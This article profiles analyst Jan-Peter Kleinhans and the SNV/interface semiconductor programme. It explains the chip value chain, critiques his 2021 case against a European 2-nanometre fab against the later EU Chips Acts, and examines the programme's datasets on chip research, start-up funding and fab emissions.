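# Jan-Peter Kleinhans and the semiconductor policy programme at SNV and interface

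## Kleinhans, the programme and how chips are made

Jan-Peter Kleinhans is a policy analyst who works on semiconductors, the chips that store and process data in devices from phones to power grids. From 2020 to 2024 he ran the semiconductor programme at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a non-profit technology policy think tank in Berlin now called interface. The programme studies which companies and countries the world depends on for chips, and what European governments could do about that dependence. Its staff analyse market data collected by others, build their own datasets, and give testimony and advice to governments. Whether this makes Kleinhans a leading European voice on chips policy depends on what conclusions each kind of work can support.

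### From connected devices to chips

Kleinhans has a bachelor's degree in business informatics from Darmstadt and a master's in communication theory from Uppsala, according to *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a speaker biography from the electronics trade fair productronica. He joined SNV in 2014 and first worked on the security of the Internet of Things, meaning consumer devices with a network connection. The project treated insecure devices as an economic problem. It examined why the market fails to produce devices that consumers can trust, and whether standards, certification and market surveillance could give manufacturers a reason to make their devices more secure.

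From 2018 to 2020 he worked on the security of mobile networks, especially 5G, and presented the results to German and NATO parliamentarians, among others. The hard question was how far to trust the companies that sell network equipment. An operator depends on its vendor for repairs and software updates for as long as the network runs, so inspecting the hardware once does little to show whether the vendor can be trusted. interface's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a staff profile from his time there, traces his interest in chips to this question.

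The link is probably Huawei, the Chinese 5G vendor that Western governments argued about most. From 2019 the US government imposed three export control measures on the company, including one that cut off its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, from American design software and another that barred chip factories from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei. European governments had been asking whether Huawei was trustworthy, and now it was unclear whether Huawei could get modern chips at all. That depended on a few makers of software and machinery that hardly anyone in the 5G debate had discussed.

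### The programme and its people

SNV started its chip programme in 2020 under the name Technology and Geopolitics, with money from four European governments. The programme still had that name in June 2022, according to USCC's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2022), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. By May 2024 it had taken the narrower, more accurate name Global Chip Dynamics.

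Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) announced on 31 January that it would change its own name, explaining that it wanted to work across Europe and needed a name that people outside Germany could pronounce. It became interface in June 2024. Earlier publications carry the SNV name, although interface now hosts them.

Kleinhans rarely wrote alone. Nurzat Baisakova co-wrote the first paper, and Julia Christina Hess co-wrote most of the later ones. Wiebke Denkena and Pegah Maham joined Kleinhans and Hess for a study of start-up funding, and Denkena also worked with them on a paper about the role of governments. Laurenz Hemmen worked with Kleinhans and Hess on chip research. Kleinhans worked on China with John Lee, an analyst from outside the think tank. Much of Kleinhans's work is therefore the work of a small group, and several people share credit for the datasets in particular.

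Kleinhans appears to have moved from SNV to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its member governments on economic policy, in the middle of 2024. In May, the author note in Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* (2024), a report on older-generation Chinese chips that he helped to write, still listed him as project director at SNV. On 17 September, Gerresheim and Krahé (2024) thanked him as a member of the OECD in *Zurecht umstritten* ("Rightly controversial"), a German paper on the subsidy for Intel's planned factory in Magdeburg. These dates only roughly bracket the move, since author notes can be out of date.

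Kleinhans is now a policy analyst at the OECD, attached to one division for digital connectivity and another for productivity and innovation, according to *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, an OECD speaker listing for March 2026. He still works on semiconductors there. Kleinhans and Jha's *The chip landscape*, which the OECD published in December 2025, maps the locations of the world's chip factories and lists both of them as staff of the OECD's science and technology directorate. His old interface profile, which is out of date, still lists him as programme lead, while interface's page for his 2022 *Position Statement* lists him as a "Former Team Member".

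Hess now leads the programme. She joined the think tank in 2019 and first worked on AI and foreign policy, according to interface's *Julia Christina Hess*. Her main co-author is Maria Nowicka. The programme's two guiding questions are how Europe can secure its supply of chips and how it can stay competitive, according to its own description, interface's *Global Chip Dynamics*. Both would have been familiar to Kleinhans. The recent work, though, focuses more on the environment, covering emissions from chip production and the energy that AI data centres need.

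### How a chip is made

The programme began with a primer for policy makers, *The global semiconductor value chain* by Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020). The value chain is the set of steps and suppliers, spread over many countries, that turns a chip design into a packaged chip. Most of the programme's later arguments rely on the reader knowing how this chain works.

Production has three steps:

- **Design.** Engineers work out the circuit. This takes skill and a great deal of research money: designing a chip for the 10-nanometre generation cost around $170 million in 2016, and one for the 5-nanometre generation more than $540 million in 2020.
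- **Fabrication.** A factory, or fab, builds the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of (usually) silicon. Machines deposit a layer of material, lithography equipment marks out where the material should stay, and etching removes the rest. The full process runs to hundreds of steps. A modern fab cost well over $15 billion in 2020.
- **Packaging.** Workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, test them and enclose them in a protective case. This step needs more labour and earns thinner margins. A new packaging line cost $100 million to $200 million in 2018, something like a hundredth of the price of a fab.

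The industry calls fabrication the front end and packaging the back end.

A process node, such as the "10-nanometre generation", is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes with smaller numbers have smaller transistors (the switches that make up a circuit), so more fit on each chip. The numbers once referred to a physical dimension but no longer measure any part of the chip, and the OECD treats them as "a very rough proxy" for how advanced a fab is. In the programme's papers of 2021 and 2022, cutting-edge nodes are roughly those below 10 nanometres and mature nodes those of 40 nanometres or above.

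The size of a fab is usually measured by its wafer capacity, the number of wafers it can start in a month. Wafers come in several diameters, so the OECD converts its counts into 8-inch equivalents. A 300-millimetre wafer, the standard size for advanced chips, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. Capacity doesn't reflect the type of chip made, so a fab that makes simple power chips can have the same capacity as one that makes AI processors.

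### Three business models

An integrated device manufacturer designs, makes and packages its own chips. Intel and Samsung work this way, as does Infineon in Germany for many of its products. This was once normal, but as design and fabrication grew more expensive, many companies kept only one step. A fabless company, such as Nvidia or Qualcomm, designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Other contractors specialise in packaging, though foundries increasingly package the most advanced chips themselves.

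Several European manufacturers make some chips in their own fabs and send the rest to a foundry, an approach the industry calls "fab-lite". STMicroelectronics expected to outsource 30% of its fabrication, and NXP chose TSMC to make its new automotive platform. A chip sold under a European brand may therefore have been made outside Europe.

Kleinhans and Baisakova use an AMD processor to show how these companies fit together. AMD is an American fabless company whose processors run on x86, the basic instruction set behind almost every personal computer. Only AMD, Intel and VIA Technologies in Taiwan hold the patents needed to build x86 chips. Like every chip designer, AMD relies on electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the circuit. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor dominated the EDA market when the primer came out. All three were based in the United States, although Siemens owned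 Mentor. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, such as one for a USB connection, so they don't have to draw everything from scratch.

Designers have to choose a particular node at a particular foundry early, because a design fits only one production process. Moving a chip from Samsung's 7-nanometre node to TSMC's node of the same name means redesigning almost all of it, which takes years for a cutting-edge chip. Two foundries with similar nodes therefore can't replace each other in an emergency, even though they look interchangeable in a table of market shares.

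AMD's design then goes to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which use supplies from several other countries. The wafers come from a few specialists, led by Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco. The chemicals and gases, many of them also from Japanese companies, may contain no more than about one part per billion of impurities. The machines come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. To make chips below 7 nanometres, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML itself has about 5,000 suppliers, and for certain parts of these machines it has only one.

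The finished wafers go from TSMC to SPIL, a packaging contractor, which turns them into processors that AMD can sell. Intel's competing processors use the same x86 instructions, but Intel does nearly all of this work in-house. Two chips that do the same job in a laptop can therefore have supply chains with quite different weak points.

### Concentration and chokepoints

Most of the primer's figures are from 2019 and now out of date, but they show how concentrated some of these markets had become. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States held 95% of the $62.5 billion market for DRAM, the short-term memory that every computer needs. In 2005, eight firms held a similar share. DRAM is a commodity with volatile prices and expensive fabs that age quickly, so companies that could not keep pace with Samsung dropped out or merged. Five suppliers controlled 90% of the market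 for silicon wafers, which had more than 20 suppliers in the 1990s. Wafers make up only 5–10% of a fab's operating costs, but a fab cannot run without them.

Analog chips, which handle signals from the physical world such as radio waves or the current in an electric motor, gain little from smaller transistors. Their makers compete on knowledge of the application and can do without the newest fabs. Many more companies survive in this part of the industry than in the part that depends on those fabs. Europe's strengths are analog chips and chips for cars, where a supplier may have to keep making the same part for up to 30 years without changing the process.

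Kleinhans and Baisakova took nearly all of these figures from market research firms, industry associations and company reports. These sources are reasonable for a primer, but their figures usually assign sales to the country where a company has its headquarters. TSMC and SK Hynix both ran fabs in China, which added to Chinese wafer capacity while the revenue counted as Taiwanese or South Korean. A fab's location matters most in an earthquake or a blockade, while export bans depend more on which government has legal power over the company. The primer includes some figures by location and some by headquarters, and its broad picture has held up. In its 2025 paper, the OECD still found wafer capacity concentrated in five economies.

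The paper calls the narrowest points "choke points" and defines them as technologies or steps with only one or two suppliers in the world. Its main example, EDA software, does not quite fit because it had three suppliers. Washington had power over HiSilicon because all three worked from the United States. A better definition, which also matches how governments have behaved, is a step or supply that so few firms *or countries* control that they can cut others off.

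Japan did something similar in July 2019, when it restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean fabs relied on, in what the industry regarded as an unrelated political dispute. South Korean companies responded by investing in their own production. So a chokepoint may become less effective once a government uses it, though a chemical is presumably much easier to replace than ASML. In 2020 Kleinhans and Baisakova left open whether the American and Japanese measures were isolated cases or the start of a trend.

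They closed with three questions for governments. The first is how a country can keep its access to foreign suppliers, which is mainly a job for trade and foreign policy. The second is how industrial policy can create leverage by strengthening domestic companies so that other countries depend on them in turn. The third is how to make the chain more resilient by spreading out the parts that sit in too few places, above all contract chip manufacturing.

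These aims can conflict. ASML's monopoly gives Europe leverage, but it also leaves fabs in Taiwan and South Korea dependent on a single supplier, which makes the chain fragile. The primer does not rank the three aims or set a budget for any of them. It does rule out the popular answer of self-sufficiency, since no region, including the United States, came close to making chips entirely on its own, and Kleinhans and Baisakova did not expect any region to do so.

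## Evidence from market data: the case against a 2-nanometre fab in Europe

In March 2021 the European Commission proposed that by 2030 Europe should make 20% of the world's chips, about twice its share at the time, and have cutting-edge fabs, with 2 nanometres as the goal. A month later Kleinhans (2021), in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe*, called the 2-nanometre fab a bad investment. As in the primer, he relied almost entirely on published market data, and his contribution was the argument.

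### Who would buy the chips?

A fab for 5-nanometre chips cost close to $20 billion to build and more than $1 billion a year to run. The owner has only a few years to earn back the price of the equipment, so the fab has to be full nearly all the time. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, used 93–99% of its capacity in 2020. A new European fab would need large, steady orders almost from the start. More than ten foundries could make chips at 40 nanometres or above, but only TSMC and Samsung could still do so at 7 nanometres and below.

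Kleinhans did not think European companies could provide the demand a 2-nanometre fab would need. Only a handful designed chips for 7 or 5 nanometres, including NXP, STMicroelectronics, Ericsson and the start-up SiPearl. Europe's big chip companies mostly sell sensors, power chips and microcontrollers (small processors that control a single device) to carmakers and industrial firms, and few of these products need a cutting-edge node. Phones and laptops generate the volumes that pay for cutting-edge fabs, but few European companies make these devices. European manufacturers supplied four of the 35 chips in one Samsung phone from 2020.

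The remaining potential customers were American companies such as Apple and Nvidia. They could already order from TSMC and Samsung in Asia, and both foundries were planning fabs in the United States. An American company would also have to redesign its chip for a new European foundry, and no other foundry could make that version. This objection is much weaker if TSMC runs the European fab, because TSMC could probably make the same design in Taiwan, Arizona or Europe. Kleinhans accepted that, but still saw no reason for an American company to choose Europe.

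Kleinhans wanted governments to fund chip design first and to spend any money for fabs on nodes of 14 nanometres and above, where Europe was also short of capacity. GlobalFoundries in Dresden, at 22 nanometres, was the only EU foundry offering anything more modern than mature nodes. He did not estimate what the design programme would cost. He noted that the Commission had announced plans to strengthen chip design in 2013 and again in 2018, while Europe's position got worse. He meant this as a criticism of the Commission, but it is also a reason to doubt that his own recommendation would work.

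### What the market data show

The capacity figures come from IC Insights, a market research firm. European wafer capacity grew by 18% between 2010 and 2020, against 67% in Taiwan, 126% in South Korea and 205% in China. Japan's capacity grew by only 21%, so slow growth was not unique to Europe. Almost half of Europe's capacity was at 180 nanometres or larger, a technology more than 20 years old that still suits power chips and sensors.

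Europe's share of world spending on chip-making equipment fell from nearly 12% in 2003 to about 3% in 2020, according to SEMI, an industry association. The decline is real, but the choice of years makes it look steeper than it was, because European spending varies widely from year to year. It was $4.2 billion in 2018, close to 7% of the world total, and was forecast to be $2.4 billion in 2020.

Kleinhans compared the accounts of European companies with those of other analog chip makers and found that all of them invested between 3% and 15% of revenue, while TSMC invested 30–50%. The Europeans had invested in new materials for power and radio chips, which their customers wanted, so the gap with TSMC doesn't show that they neglected their fabs.

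Europe's share of sales by fabless companies fell from 4% in 2010 to 2% in 2020, when American companies had 65%. Only two listed fabless companies remained in Europe, Dialog in Britain and Nordic in Norway. Neither was in the EU, and Renesas of Japan was about to buy Dialog. Kleinhans wrote that the EU's fabless industry had shrunk by 50%. In fact its market share had halved, which need not mean lower sales in a growing market.

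### A ceiling on European demand

Kleinhans supported his claim that Europe ordered too few advanced chips with a forecast by Counterpoint, another market research firm, of who would buy 7- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2021. American companies accounted for the vast majority. European companies were too small as customers to be named, so their orders fall under "Rest of Market", which made up 6% of 7-nanometre wafers and 8% of 5-nanometre wafers.

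Together with the IC Insights data, this gives an upper limit on European demand. In 2020 Taiwan could start 0.93 million wafers a month below 10 nanometres and South Korea 0.55 million, a total of 1.48 million. If every unnamed customer was European, the higher share of 8% would put European demand at about 0.12 million wafers a month (0.08 × 1.48 million).

Kleinhans does not give the size of the wafers, which determines how large that limit is. They are almost certainly 8-inch equivalents. In its company ranking for the same year, IC Insights gave Samsung 3.1 million 8-inch equivalents a month, or 14.7% of world capacity. That implies a world total of about 21 million, which matches the sum of Kleinhans's regional figures. Dividing by 2.25 converts the limit to roughly 53,000 wafers of 300 millimetres.

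This is more than a large fab needs. TSMC plans to start 40,000 such wafers a month in Dresden, and Intel's most advanced line in Ireland has a capacity of about 35,000. So the market data alone can't prove that European orders would have left a fab empty. Real European demand was surely far below the limit, because "Rest of Market" also includes every small customer in America and Asia, but the forecast doesn't show how far. Kleinhans's statement that European orders barely register is based instead on the short list of European companies with designs at these nodes, which is decent evidence but not a measurement of demand.

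The estimate also combines one firm's forecast for 2021 with another firm's capacity data for 2020. It covers 7 and 5 nanometres, while a 2-nanometre fab would have opened around 2030. Nine years is long enough for new design companies to appear, or for carmakers to start ordering advanced processors for automated driving.

### The car industry's shortage

Much of the political support for European fabs came from the chip shortage that began in late 2020. Some forecasters expected it to cut vehicle production by 6.3 to 7.1 million in 2021. In *Understanding the global chip shortages*, Kleinhans and Hess (2021) argued that several shortages with different causes were happening at once.

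Demand rose because people working from home bought computers, and because Chinese companies stockpiled chips after the American measures against Huawei. World chip sales in the second quarter of 2021 were 29% higher than a year earlier. Meanwhile fires, a snowstorm in Texas and lockdowns in Malaysia interrupted supply. Fabs had little slack, with average utilisation already at 95% in the third quarter of 2020. A wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab, so a fab can lose up to 12 weeks of production in one power cut.

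Carmakers made their own position worse by cancelling chip orders in the first half of 2020, and electronics companies took the capacity. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had almost no stock, and new chips took four to six months to make. Their choice of fabs was limited because safety rules require the production process to be certified as well as the chip. Car chips were also less than 12% of the market, so carmakers were not the foundries' most important customers.

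A cutting-edge European fab would not have eased the shortage of car chips, because most of them use mature nodes. A European foundry that could make them, which Kleinhans also considered in the April brief, would have helped only if the carmakers' suppliers already had designs for it and if it had kept capacity free for them while electronics companies were offering to fill it. More wafers would not have solved the shortages later in the supply chain. Packaging companies waited 40–50 weeks for the machines that wire up microcontrollers, and the substrates that connect many processors to their packages took more than a year to arrive.

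Kleinhans and Hess concluded that somebody has to pay for spare capacity and that chip users should keep larger stocks, as Toyota did. They relied mostly on press reports and company statements and did not estimate how much each cause contributed. This hardly matters for the argument about the cutting-edge fab, which depends only on the fact that car chips use older nodes. Their broader claim, that subsidising fabs does very little for resilience, is less secure. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% of TSMC's Dresden venture, and as both customers and shareholders they will probably have designs ready for the fab and some say over its capacity.

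### The best case for building it

Malcolm Penn, who runs the British market research firm Future Horizons, argued that a European 2-nanometre fab was possible. Kleinhans had not really denied this. He named licensing as one route, which GlobalFoundries had taken when it licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process, and called Europe's research institutes and equipment suppliers world-class. The important disagreement is over whether the fab would have enough customers, and whether it could be worth the money if it did not.

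A 2-nanometre fab in Europe could be justified if governments treat it as insurance. Kleinhans judged it as a business, and his answer on security was that Europe could buy from the new American fabs if Taiwan and South Korea were too risky. The European Commission no longer finds that reassuring. In its proposal for a new law, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), it counts the United States as well as Asia among the places on which the EU depends for chips below 5 nanometres, and warns that other governments may restrict supplies for political ends.

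This is a serious argument, and Kleinhans's reply to it is the part of the brief that has held up least well over time. But a European fab would protect against only some of the danger. It would still need American design software and machines, the same supplies that Washington used against Huawei. The Nexperia case of 2025, one of the Commission's examples, has little to do with advanced fabs. China blocked exports of simple chips that Nexperia had made in Europe and sent to China for packaging, so the step missing in Europe was packaging.

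AI has changed the market since 2021. Chip sales should reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, up 90% in a year, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), and AI-related chips may make up over 70% of the market by 2030. A market of that size has more room for another foundry. But the company that orders the wafers picks the foundry, so when a European data centre buys Nvidia processors, Nvidia decides where they are made. The boom helps a European fab only if European companies design AI chips themselves, or if European buyers insist on local production. The Commission is trying to bring about both, partly by letting public buyers consider security of supply as well as price.

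### How the forecasts turned out

Several of the 2021 forecasts can now be compared with events:

- **American fabs.** Kleinhans expected American companies to be able to order advanced chips at home within three or four years. TSMC's Arizona fab began volume production at the end of 2024, so he was right about TSMC. Samsung took longer.
- **TSMC in Europe.** He thought a new TSMC fab in the EU less likely than Intel opening its Irish fabs to outside customers. TSMC is building in Dresden, with €5 billion in German aid. Intel does offer some foundry capacity in Ireland, at 16 nanometres, but keeps its most advanced line there for its own chips.
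- **SMIC.** He doubted that China's largest foundry would manage 7 nanometres within three to five years, even if Washington relaxed its export restrictions. SMIC was making such chips by 2022, and Huawei sold a phone with one in 2023. The restrictions had become tighter in the meantime.

Kleinhans was most wrong about SMIC, because he had called the barriers to entry "insurmountable". A state willing to pay could get a company past them, at least as far as 7 nanometres. SMIC also had a large customer, Huawei, that could not go to TSMC, and no European foundry would have such a customer.

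Kleinhans was wrong about the company in Dresden but largely right about the product. The fab will make chips for existing customers at 28 and 22 nanometres and later at 16 and 12, close to the range he recommended.

Intel's project in Magdeburg came closest to testing the main argument. Intel planned to spend €30 billion on a cutting-edge fab there, with almost €10 billion in German subsidies. It cancelled the project in 2025, and the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* attributes this to weak demand. Kleinhans would have predicted that outcome. But the test is imperfect, because Intel was in financial trouble and was cutting investment elsewhere too, and a healthier company might have waited for customers.

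### From the first Chips Act to the second

The first Chips Act came into force in September 2023 and aimed to mobilise €43 billion, only about a tenth of it from the Commission's own funds. According to the European Commission, companies and governments have since committed over €52 billion to production facilities that are under way. The Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* puts the part covered by its state aid decisions at over €33 billion in public and private money.

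Europe's share is still far below 20%. The Commission puts it below 10%, and a 2024 report cited by the German Marshall Fund expected 11.7% by 2030. These percentages are a poor measure of chip manufacturing capacity. The Commission's figure covers the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU across the whole value chain, so it includes ASML's sales of machines to Taiwan. According to Kleinhans's figures, Europe had less than 6% of the world's wafer capacity in 2020.

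On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Chips Act 2.0 to replace the first act, which it now concedes was "predominantly supply-driven". It wants to do more to create demand, but it has kept the plan for an advanced fab and gives it "the highest priority" among a set of large strategic projects. The plant would make and package AI chips and other advanced chips, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. The project description mentions only a "leading-edge node", but *EU doesn’t give up on leading-edge manufacturing ambitions* (van Gerven, 2026) describes a fab below 2 nanometres.

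European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) contains these estimates, all of which combine public and private money:

| Project | Estimated investment |
|---|---|
| Advanced fab with packaging | €20–40 billion |
| Growth of fabless companies, as part of the fab project | €3–4 billion |
| Leading-edge chip design | €8–12 billion |
| Memory fab | €15–30 billion |

The new proposal gives chip design far more attention than it got in 2021. Philippe Notton, the head of SiPearl, told Science|Business that the first act had mostly favoured established companies with fabs, and that this one goes in the right direction. Separately, the EU is funding young design companies, as Euronews reported in *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). So the Commission has accepted much of Kleinhans's diagnosis but not the order of steps he proposed. It wants to build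 the fab and find the customers at the same time, which would save years if the design companies succeed but leave a very expensive fab short of orders if they don't.

The German Marshall Fund opposes the advanced fab for much the same reason as Kleinhans, that European industry mostly needs older chips. But it would spend the money on things Europe already does well, such as equipment, whereas Kleinhans wanted to repair a weakness.

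The Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026. It approved a revised version in March with reservations, including that the Commission had not sufficiently analysed the risk of spending the money inefficiently.

The proposal is not yet law and has gone to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), a briefing updated on 20 November. The fab has a price range but no budget, because the Commission can request money for the strategic projects only once the EU settles its 2028–2034 budget. ESIA, the European chip industry's association, was still asking for a reserved share of that budget in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), dated 5 November. The proposal does not name a company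 to run the fab or a country to host it. As a first step, the Commission says it "may" launch an informal call for companies to express interest.

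## The programme's own data on research, money, partnerships and emissions

Kleinhans and Jha note that until recently the chip industry collected data mainly for its own use, with little thought for what governments need to know. Governments can buy figures on sales and fabs, but there is much less data on who does the research, who funds new companies or how much the fabs pollute. From 2021 the programme assembled its own datasets on these subjects. A few people collected and sorted the data, partly by hand, and most of the datasets contain only proxies for what governments want to measure.

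### Research papers

In interface's *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), Kleinhans, Hess and Hemmen counted papers at the three leading chip conferences (IEDM, ISSCC and VLSI) to estimate each country's "research power". The dataset has 17,518 papers from 1995 to 2022. They assigned papers to countries both by the address an author gave and by the headquarters of the author's employer.

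The United States, Japan and the EU contributed the most papers over the whole period. Company papers peaked in 2003, and universities and research institutes have written more papers than companies since about 2010. China had almost no academic papers in 1995 but 86 in 2022, nearly level with the EU's 90. Within the EU, much of the work comes from two publicly supported institutes, imec in Belgium and CEA-Leti in France. In 2019, imec contributed to 48 papers and the EU's entire chip industry to 26.

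Belgium ranks high in research even though its companies publish little. In the first edition of the study, interface listed it among the five leading countries, which together contributed to about 75% of the papers, but companies headquartered in Belgium wrote only about eight papers in 28 years. In 2022, the Belgian research institute imec had 41 papers, compared with 37 for TSMC, which makes chips for much of the world.

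A falling paper count is ambiguous too, because a company may be doing less research or just publishing less of it. Japan is the best case for using papers as a proxy, since its companies' papers declined over the same decades as their role in the industry. But Kleinhans, Hess and Hemmen acknowledge that the data can't show why companies in general publish less, and they would have liked to add data on patents and investment.

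Counting companies by address or by headquarters also changes the results a lot. STMicroelectronics does most of its research in France and Italy but has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, outside the EU. French companies wrote 190 papers with EU research institutes when counted by address but only 51 when counted by headquarters, mainly because of STMicroelectronics. The study warns that since 2011 Europe's universities and institutes have worked more with companies from outside the EU than with EU companies. That finding uses the headquarters count, so some of the collaboration it treats as foreign took place between partners who were both in Grenoble.

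A broader count produces a different ranking. *The state of global chip research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers about 475,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Chinese authors contributed to 34% of them, Europeans to 18% and Americans to 15%. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the Chinese share was 50%. Several of the ten most-cited articles are about materials such as graphene, which may be a long way from use in a fab. The three conferences are probably a better guide to what the industry will use soon, but they accept so few papers that a single institute can change a country's rank.

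### Start-ups and partnerships

Hess, Denkena and colleagues (2023) did something similar for start-ups in *Who is funding the chips of the future?* They collected data on 1,418 funding rounds from 2020 to 2022, in which 2,741 investors put money into 1,144 start-ups. Their main source was monthly blog posts by one journalist, Jesse Allen of the trade publication *Semiconductor Engineering*. They filled gaps from Crunchbase, a commercial start-up database, and themselves classified the companies by their place in the value chain.

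China had 688 of the start-ups, the United States 204 and the EU 99. More than half of the start-ups worked on chip design. Chinese investors made 95% of their investments at home, compared with 71% for investors from the EU and 6% for those from Taiwan.

These percentages are based on the number of investments, not their size. A round with five investors counts as five transactions, while a single investor putting in ten times as much counts as one. Hess and colleagues chose this unit because they had no amount for 16% of the rounds and only a vague one, such as "tens of millions of yuan", for another 19%. The study therefore can't show whether Europe's start-ups are short of money, which is probably what a European government would most like to know.

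The dataset also covers mostly one year, with 136 rounds from 2020 and 951 from 2022. Other reports confirm that funding rose steeply, but Hess and colleagues point out that Allen may also have covered the subject more thoroughly over time. China's lead is large enough that it would probably remain even if the sample were quite biased. It shows how many companies Chinese investors, some of them linked to the state, were willing to back, but not whether those companies will sell competitive chips.

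Agreements between governments are even weaker evidence. In *Chip Diplomacy*, Hess and Kleinhans (2023) surveyed bilateral and trilateral partnerships that mention chips. They traced the rise in these agreements to the shortages of the early 2020s, after which governments first announced subsidies and then accepted that they could not bring the whole value chain home. Packaging, for example, is too expensive to move back to the United States, so the US government wanted to move it to friendly countries ("friend-shoring").

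An agreement that mentions chips may not commit its signatories to anything. When a working group of the United States and its East Asian partners met in February 2023, Taiwan's foreign ministry reported that the group had discussed supply chain resilience and possible directions for future cooperation. Hess and Kleinhans left open which partnerships would produce results. A list of agreements shows whom governments want to work with, but one would need to look for new packaging plants or joint research to learn whether they are working together.

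### How company reports become emissions data

Under Hess the programme began studying the environmental impact of chip production. In June 2024 she published interface's *Chip Production's Ecological Footprint*, a study of the energy, water and chemicals that fabs use. She argued that Europe had paid little attention to the industry's pollution, partly because most of it happened elsewhere, but that new European fabs would bring more of it to Europe. EU chip production emitted between 10.7 and 13.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2021. If the EU reached its goal of 20% of world production by 2030, these emissions would at least quadruple and could exceed 100 million tonnes, more than the emissions of the EU chemical industry.

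The EU is far below 20% of world production, so this is no longer a realistic forecast for 2030. The upper figure of 100 million tonnes would be surprising even if the EU reached that share, because worldwide production would emit about 500 million tonnes at the same rate. The companies in the programme's later dataset, which have about two thirds of world capacity, reported 145 million tonnes for 2023. That total includes the emissions they disclosed for suppliers and customers, except those of one company, whose figure is larger than all the others combined.

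Hess and Semenova built that dataset from chip manufacturers' annual sustainability reports (*Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, 2025). Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a largely voluntary accounting standard that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's own sites. In a fab, fluorinated gases and wet chemicals cause 80–90% of these emissions. Fabs use the gases to etch wafers and clean equipment, and one of them, nitrogen trifluoride, warms the climate about 17,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity a fab buys. Scope 3 covers emissions across the value chain, from mining raw materials to powering finished chips in data centres.

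Hess and Semenova started with the 59 companies that could each process more than 100,000 wafers a month. Only 28 published usable figures, though these companies had 68% of world capacity. Their reported totals were:

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions (million tonnes) | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Purchased-energy emissions (million tonnes) | 22.7 | 38.9 |
| Value-chain emissions, without Wolfspeed (million tonnes) | 11.7 | 87.4 |
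| Energy use (terawatt-hours) | 58.3 | 131.3 |

The true totals are higher, since 31 large companies are missing. Some had no report in English, while others, such as Bosch and Sony, were left out because chips are only part of their business. The missing companies include CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of memory chips. Memory production uses especially large amounts of fluorinated gases, so the dataset may miss a larger share of direct emissions than of wafer capacity.

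Gaps in the data also distort the trends. Hess and Semenova left missing years blank for every company except Samsung, so a company that started reporting in 2018 adds nothing to the total for 2015. Some of the growth in the table may therefore come from more companies reporting. Samsung was too large to leave out, but before 2020 it published one figure for chips, phones and washing machines together. For those years, Hess and Semenova assumed that chips caused about 95% of Samsung's direct emissions, the average share from 2020 to 2023. That seems safe, because the share hardly changed over those four years.

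The same method works badly for value-chain emissions. Samsung's company-wide figure rose from 15 million tonnes in 2020 to 123 million in 2021, almost certainly because the company began to report more of its emissions. The estimate for its chip division therefore jumped from 2 million to nearly 17 million tonnes in one year. That jump accounts for about a fifth of the increase in the whole dataset between 2015 and 2023.

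Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips, is an even more extreme case. It reported more than 300 million tonnes for 2023, 13 times as much as Intel, because it included the emissions from products that contain its chips. Hess and Semenova sensibly left it out of their main comparison, where it would have raised the 2023 total from 87 million tonnes to 395 million. As long as companies can choose what to include, those that disclose the most will appear to pollute the most, and readers can learn very little about actual pollution from the sevenfold rise in the table.

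Energy use rose by 125%, while reported emissions from purchased energy rose by only 71%. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the power became cleaner, because the table uses "market-based" figures, from which a company may deduct renewable energy certificates it has bought, even if its fab runs on coal power. "Location-based" figures use the average emissions of the local grid. Among companies that published both, the location-based total for 2023 was 50% higher than the market-based total, and for Intel it was six times as high. Only 15 of the 28 companies reported location-based figures that year, so energy use is a better guide to the trend than either set of emissions figures.

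Anyone can download the data and the company reports behind them, so others can correct these problems or make different choices, which is an advantage over commercial market data.

### Are direct emissions rising again?

Direct emissions reached 27.2 million tonnes in 2021 and then fell by 30% in two years. Hess and Semenova thought the main reason was probably a slump in the memory market, which shrank by 37% in 2023 and left some fabs running at little more than 60% of capacity. Emissions from Samsung's chip division fell from 7.3 million to 3.5 million tonnes, nearly half of the total decline. A fall that large suggests the slump was not the only cause, and Samsung had also installed 16 new systems for treating waste gases.

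Hess and Nowicka's *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again*, published by interface in January 2026, reported a 7% increase for 2024. Hess and Nowicka suggested that AI was partly responsible. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, and more layers require more etching and cleaning. The dataset now covers 29 companies with 76.4% of world capacity, according to the website of interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*.

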